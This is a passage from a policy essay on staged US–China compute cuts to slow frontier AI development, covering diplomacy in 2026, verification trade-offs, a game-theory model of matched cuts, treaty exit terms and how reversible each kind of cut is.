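| Destroy part of the chips | Continues if developers protect it from the cut | Has no protected share | Competes with other customers for fewer chips |
| Limit training runs and restrict research | Small experiments remain possible, but the research rules forbid many of them | Small studies fit easily, while work on new large models needs an exception | Continues with existing models |
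| Cap the share used for capability research | Shrinks sharply, but may still support dozens of projects | Gets a reserved share | Gets more compute |
| Keep the compute and give up riskier methods | Continues with permitted methods under joint supervision | Gets large models and many AI assistants | Gets more compute and better models |

The conditions that let safety research continue after a compute cut would also help researchers find more efficient algorithms. For their safety research, Chen and colleagues needed a capable AI assistant, small experiments and an automatic score. Someone with the same tools could test for capability instead of safety. Chen and colleagues are concerned that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

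Barnett suggests that strict caps could also push researchers towards methods that take little compute to discover and work well in small systems. Those methods are the most useful to a covert project and would weaken a limit on training the fastest.

This makes it hard to design a cut that both lasts and spares safety research. If AI labour can replace compute, as Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate suggests, safety researchers could manage with few chips, but so could capability researchers, and the cut would soon lose its effect. If labour cannot replace compute, the cut would last much longer, but safety researchers could not run the large experiments that some of their questions require. Reserving some compute for them would help in that case, though some of their results might also make models more capable.

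The parties could learn which case they were in by measuring efficiency between stages. The agency in MIRI's draft would already test what a given amount of training compute can produce. If efficiency had barely risen since the last cut, a lack of experiments would probably be holding researchers back, and another cut would have a lasting effect. If efficiency had kept rising at the old rate, cutting chips alone would gain little time, and the parties would have to limit how developers use AI systems in capability research.

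## The case that rivals will not accept or keep staged cuts

Even if inspectors could verify a cut and enough research continued after it, two rival governments would still have to sign the agreement and keep to it. Sceptics doubt they would do either, because the leading country wants to keep its lead and the other does not want to give up its chance of catching up.

### Why China might refuse

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, argue that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", which presumably means holding back Chinese AI from outside, for example by cutting off chips. The United States would then give this up in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

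An example shows why the threat might matter. Suppose the United States has 5 times as much compute as China, and the Chinese government expects the ratio to fall to 2 to 1 within five years without an agreement (the forecast is invented). Equal percentage cuts would keep the ratio at 5 to 1, so China would do better by refusing. The United States could offer a schedule under which the ratio gradually fell to 2 to 1. Or it could tighten its controls until China expected the ratio to stay at 5 to 1 even without an agreement, so that equal cuts would no longer take away China's chance to catch up.

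The two governments would also have to agree on what would happen without a deal, and commentators already disagree about that. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) argues that Chinese models are catching up and that China is adding power stations much faster than the United States. On that view, a slowdown now would limit China just as those advantages began to matter. But the December Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* describes a widening American lead and cites a Reuters report that tighter controls had slowed Chinese progress within weeks. If each government believes the forecast that favours it, they will not agree on a ratio for the cuts.

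Chinese officials also distrust the people proposing a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for both pacing and tighter export controls, to keep democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

The US and Chinese governments may not fear the same thing. In The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat to humanity. Chinese companies have too little compute to worry about self-improving AI any time soon, and the government is more afraid that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party, a risk that cutting chips would do little to reduce.

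Throttling has its own problems as a bargaining tool. The American government has to be able to remove the controls if China agrees, and this may be getting harder. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add further export controls to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over chip sales to firms suspected of redirecting the chips to China. A president could not easily bargain away controls written into law. The threat of throttling also encourages China to make its own chips, which weakens later threats. China can also retaliate. According to GZERO Media, it did so effectively in the 2025 trade war, and President Trump then backed down.

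### Why the leader might refuse

*Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article on the defence website War on the Rocks, examines a much weaker bargain than a cut. Each side would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. Both would gain if neither expected a small lead to last, because each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

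If a large enough lead brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the country ahead would lose by warning its rivals and would have even less reason to accept a cut. The article also cautions that nuclear arms control rested partly on both sides accepting parity and their own vulnerability, and that a race for a permanent monopoly might offer no comparable basis for restraint. Better verification would not help, because it cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

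### More assurance can mean fewer secrets

The article opens with the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors had to visit some sites because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use the visits to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, as no technical expert had worked out that three inspections were enough or that seven were necessary. The negotiators also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

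Negotiators over AI would face the same choice whenever they set a sampling rate. If a violation affected 1 percent of the work, inspectors would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding it and about 460 for a 99 percent chance. Governments would have to decide which chance is high enough, because statistics cannot settle that.

The article's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose inspectors receive regular reports on how busy a site's chips are. Analysts with good AI tools could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, and work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could assemble compute for a military project. They could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better tools. The monitored country would then want to report less, and opponents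 of the agreement in the other country could use the resulting uncertainty to demand more inspections.

A War on the Rocks article draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. A missile silo is large and immobile and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. A data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but its work is as hard to classify as a fermenter's. The article therefore calls for "filterable" monitoring, which separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country confirm what the inspectors kept. It describes the idea that this could work against a hostile state as conjecture.

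The objection is weaker against destroying chips, because confirming that a chip was shredded reveals no secret work. A rival would still learn from the baseline declaration where the remaining chips were, which would be useful in a war. The objection is much stronger against limits on research shares or methods, because inspectors would have to keep learning what the chips were being used for as long as the agreement lasted.

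### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No public agreement between the United States and China limits either country's compute.

| Arrangement | Date in 2026 | What it contains | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary controls and audits at six American companies | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September | Exchanges on testing, and alerts about serious incidents | None |
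| Human control of military decisions | 19 November | No major military operation without human involvement | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced 20 November | No details published | None announced |

Trump signed the one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies analyses its wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but nobody could enforce this. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards.

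The dialogue with China is mainly about information. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed at the September summit to set up an incident channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release. The American trade representative said export controls were not on the agenda for the September AI talks, so at that point nobody was negotiating the exchange Salib recommends.

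Bessent revealed the understanding on military decisions in a television interview after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved in military decisions* notes that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor compliance.

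A day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of their content or timing. Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, so the promise is still a change. But at the Asia-Pacific summit that same week, he rejected any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. He also told the reporters that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would rule out the sites in Mongolia that Plan A depends on.

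The United States restricted only China's compute that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

The Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) on 14 September, when fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. The full title adds that readers should not count the two leaders out either. The autumn's results fit the first half of this advice better, although the two leaders have kept talking and The Straits Times expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

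### Small first steps

Supporters of diplomacy reply that the two countries should begin with something easier than a cut. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks even limited contact could show each side what safety practices the other uses, and so make the race somewhat less dangerous.

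Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings of technical experts, with no trading of concessions. Red lines might follow after a gradual process had restored some trust. This is a sensible way to begin, but it does not test whether either side would give something up, because neither is asked to. The first test would be a small matched cut, such as each side closing one data centre.

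A sceptic can point out that the nuclear talks achieved little until the danger became obvious. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, they produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have had no similar experience with AI. In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Council doubts that China would accept limits on its own AI development as readily.

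The same history is also a reason to prepare. If a serious AI accident changed leaders' minds, having a hotline, a tested inspection method and a draft agreement already in place would let them act within months.

### When matching a cut pays

The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that a slowdown requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. A standard game theory model shows what that would take. Suppose countries A and B go through a series of stages, and in each stage, each country either makes its agreed cut or secretly holds back. The payoffs below are in invented units of national benefit.

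| | B cuts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If there is only one stage, A does better by holding back, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B does not hold back, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both hold back and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

A series of stages changes this. Suppose that once either side holds back, the other finds out at the end of the stage, and both stop cutting for good. Let w be the chance that another stage follows the present one. The expected totals are:

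always matching = 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)

holding back now = 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

Matching is better when w is above 50 percent. If w is 90 percent, matching is worth 30 and holding back is worth 14. If w is 40 percent, matching is worth 5 and holding back is worth about 5.7. Each country has to expect the arrangement to continue, but neither has to trust the other.

Dividing the cut into six-month stages makes matching the better choice. If the risk of collapse is constant, an agreement with a 40 percent chance of surviving a two-year stage has about an 80 percent chance of surviving each six-month stage. But shorter stages help only if inspectors also work faster. If they still need two years to discover cheating, the cheater gets the higher payoff for four stages, and dividing the cut gives no advantage. Stages should therefore be no shorter than the time it takes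 to check them.

A decisive advantage can overturn the result. Suppose that holding back for one stage gives A a probability p of a lead that B can never reverse, that this lead is worth 100, and that the series then ends. With w at 90 percent, holding back is worth:

5 + 100p + 9 × (1 − p) = 14 + 91p

Holding back is worth more than the 30 from matching once p is above about 18 percent. If a brief lead were certain to be decisive, holding back would be worth 105, and matching would be better only if each stage had at least a 97 percent chance of leading to another. B can make the same calculation, so each side must also worry that the other is about to cheat.

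The result reverses again if the winner cannot control what it builds. Suppose holding back carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −100, which lowers its average payoff by 10. Holding back is then worth −5 instead of 5 if B cuts, and −9 instead of 1 if B also holds back, so A should cut whatever B does. This is Scher's argument that an uncontrollable superintelligence would give its owner no advantage. Negotiations may therefore depend more on whether leaders see superintelligence as a prize or a disaster than on the terms of the cut.

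Real countries would not have identical payoffs, and the country ahead is more likely to turn one stage of cheating into a decisive lead. The example still suggests a reason to start early. While AI is far from giving anyone a decisive advantage, p is low and matching is easy to sustain. As AI gets closer to that point, p rises, and the agreement becomes hardest to keep when it is most needed. A deep cut could lower p by slowing everyone down, or raise it by making hidden chips a bigger advantage.

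### Cutting at home first

The United States could avoid the bargaining problem for a while by limiting its own developers. Representative Kat Cammack, quoted in The Week, thinks China wants this and would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down".

ChinaTalk reports that Chinese models are only about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, although the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese laboratories. The Institute for Progress estimates that this compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies make up half of that lead by training on the output of American models. ChinaTalk uses "drafting", a cycling term, for all the ways a follower benefits from the leader, including copying proven techniques and waiting for expensive training data to become cheap.

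A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 3 months to the lead if all doublings count equally. If the United States halved its compute, its advantage would fall to 8 times and its lead from compute to about 10 months. It would still be ahead, with a real lead of about 5 months if drafting still recovered half of the lead from compute, or about 3 months if drafting still recovered a fixed 6.5 months.

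The AI Futures Project's rule would cut much deeper, taking away 92 percent of the capability research compute of the developer in the earlier example. If every American laboratory lost as much and Chinese ones lost nothing, the American advantage would shrink from 16 times to 1.25 times, and the lead to about a month. This calculation is rough, because it treats all compute alike and ignores how long the effects take to appear. But domestic cuts look tolerable up to about half, and much riskier near the levels that would slow AI most.

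Other policies could give the United States more room. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its new protections have reduced the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though the company expects copiers to find ways around them. Laboratories could also wait longer to release finished models, which would leave Chinese companies less to copy. Delaying releases would preserve the lead without any cuts, so it would not slow capability research.

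A domestic cut might also weaken the American position in later talks, since the United States would already have given up what it could have offered in exchange. The United States could make the cut conditional, for example by limiting research for a year and extending the limit only if China began to match it.

### How an agreement ends

A government is more likely to sign a treaty if it knows how its obligations could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of eight treaties on weapons and the environment. None of the treaties specifies when its purpose will have been achieved and it can end. The exit terms mainly cover early withdrawal, which they often allow when "extraordinary events" threaten a member's supreme interests.

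Members have used these exits or found others. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Paris climate agreement twice. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise the withdrawal. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty by giving notice. Russia suspended its participation in the last successor to START, New START, before that treaty expired. A member left or suspended its participation in at least five of the eight cases, counting New START with START, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris agreement remained in force.

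Finke then grades possible conditions for loosening an AI agreement. He assumes the agreement limits training compute, includes China and the NATO countries, and relies mainly on reputation for enforcement. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the danger has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell when the parties have met it.

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
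|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke considers accuracy the most important quality of a condition for loosening the limits. Progress in safety is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but nobody has agreed on how to measure that progress. He therefore recommends starting the limits now and working out the conditions later. The agreement would run for 5 years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for 2 years or let it end. A member could withdraw over extraordinary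 events with 4 months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

In the model of matched cuts, if the end date is known, each side gains by withholding its cut in the last stage, because there is no later stage to lose. Both sides can foresee this, so they have less reason to make the cut before it, and so on back to the first. Finke also worries that developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the final years preparing to race. The possible extension helps because nobody knows for certain which stage will be the last.

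Deadlock would also favour whoever wanted the limits to end, because under Finke's terms a country could refuse to extend them. MIRI would keep its limits until safety researchers had a long record of success. Finke's version is therefore easier to sign, but also easier for a country to wait out.

### The chance of a breakdown

One Plan A author thinks a slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Another estimates a 20 percent or so risk that a covert project overtakes the legal ones or is on course to, but considers a breakdown the more neglected danger.

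A 50 percent chance of failure over ten years is about 7 percent a year if the risk is constant. The chance of failure would then be 29 percent over the 5 years that Finke proposes and 88 percent over thirty years, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks alignment will take decades. The estimates are personal judgements about a plan in which compute grows, and an agreement that required repeated sacrifices might fail sooner. But a yearly risk of 7 percent would not by itself make matching cuts foolish. In the model, each one-year stage would have a 93 percent chance of leading to another, far above the 50 percent needed if no brief lead is decisive.

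### How quickly each kind of cut can be undone

If an agreement does fail, the kind of cut decides how fast the race resumes and who starts it with an advantage.

| Type of cut | Time to undo it | What a country needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips moved from capability research to other work | Hours or days | A decision, and customers who can wait |
| Chips switched off and stored | Days, or longer if engineers removed cables or cooling | Power and working equipment |
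| Chips destroyed, factories still running | About 7 months for a 50 percent cut and under 2 years for 90 percent, at the growth rate AI 2027 projected | New chips |
| Chips and factories destroyed | Perhaps a decade or more, on MIRI's estimate | A new supply chain |

A reversible cut is easier to accept but also easier to break, whereas destruction slows down both the cheater and the victim.

However, destroying chips would set China back for longer than the United States. The United States can buy the best chips from TSMC, while American controls keep most of them from China. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own. If the agreement broke down, the United States could therefore replace its chips sooner, even if both countries had destroyed the same percentage. China would have reason to prefer switching chips off, or to demand limits on new production that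 outlasted the agreement.

The notice period should also depend on the type of cut. A country that gave 4 months' notice after destroying its chips would still need time to replace many of them, so its rival would have warning before a race began. If the country had stored its chips instead, it could restart the day the notice period ended, or earlier if it broke the terms. The parties could require stored chips to stay off, with inspectors present, throughout the notice period, and keep some of each country's chips in a third country that would release them only when the period ended.
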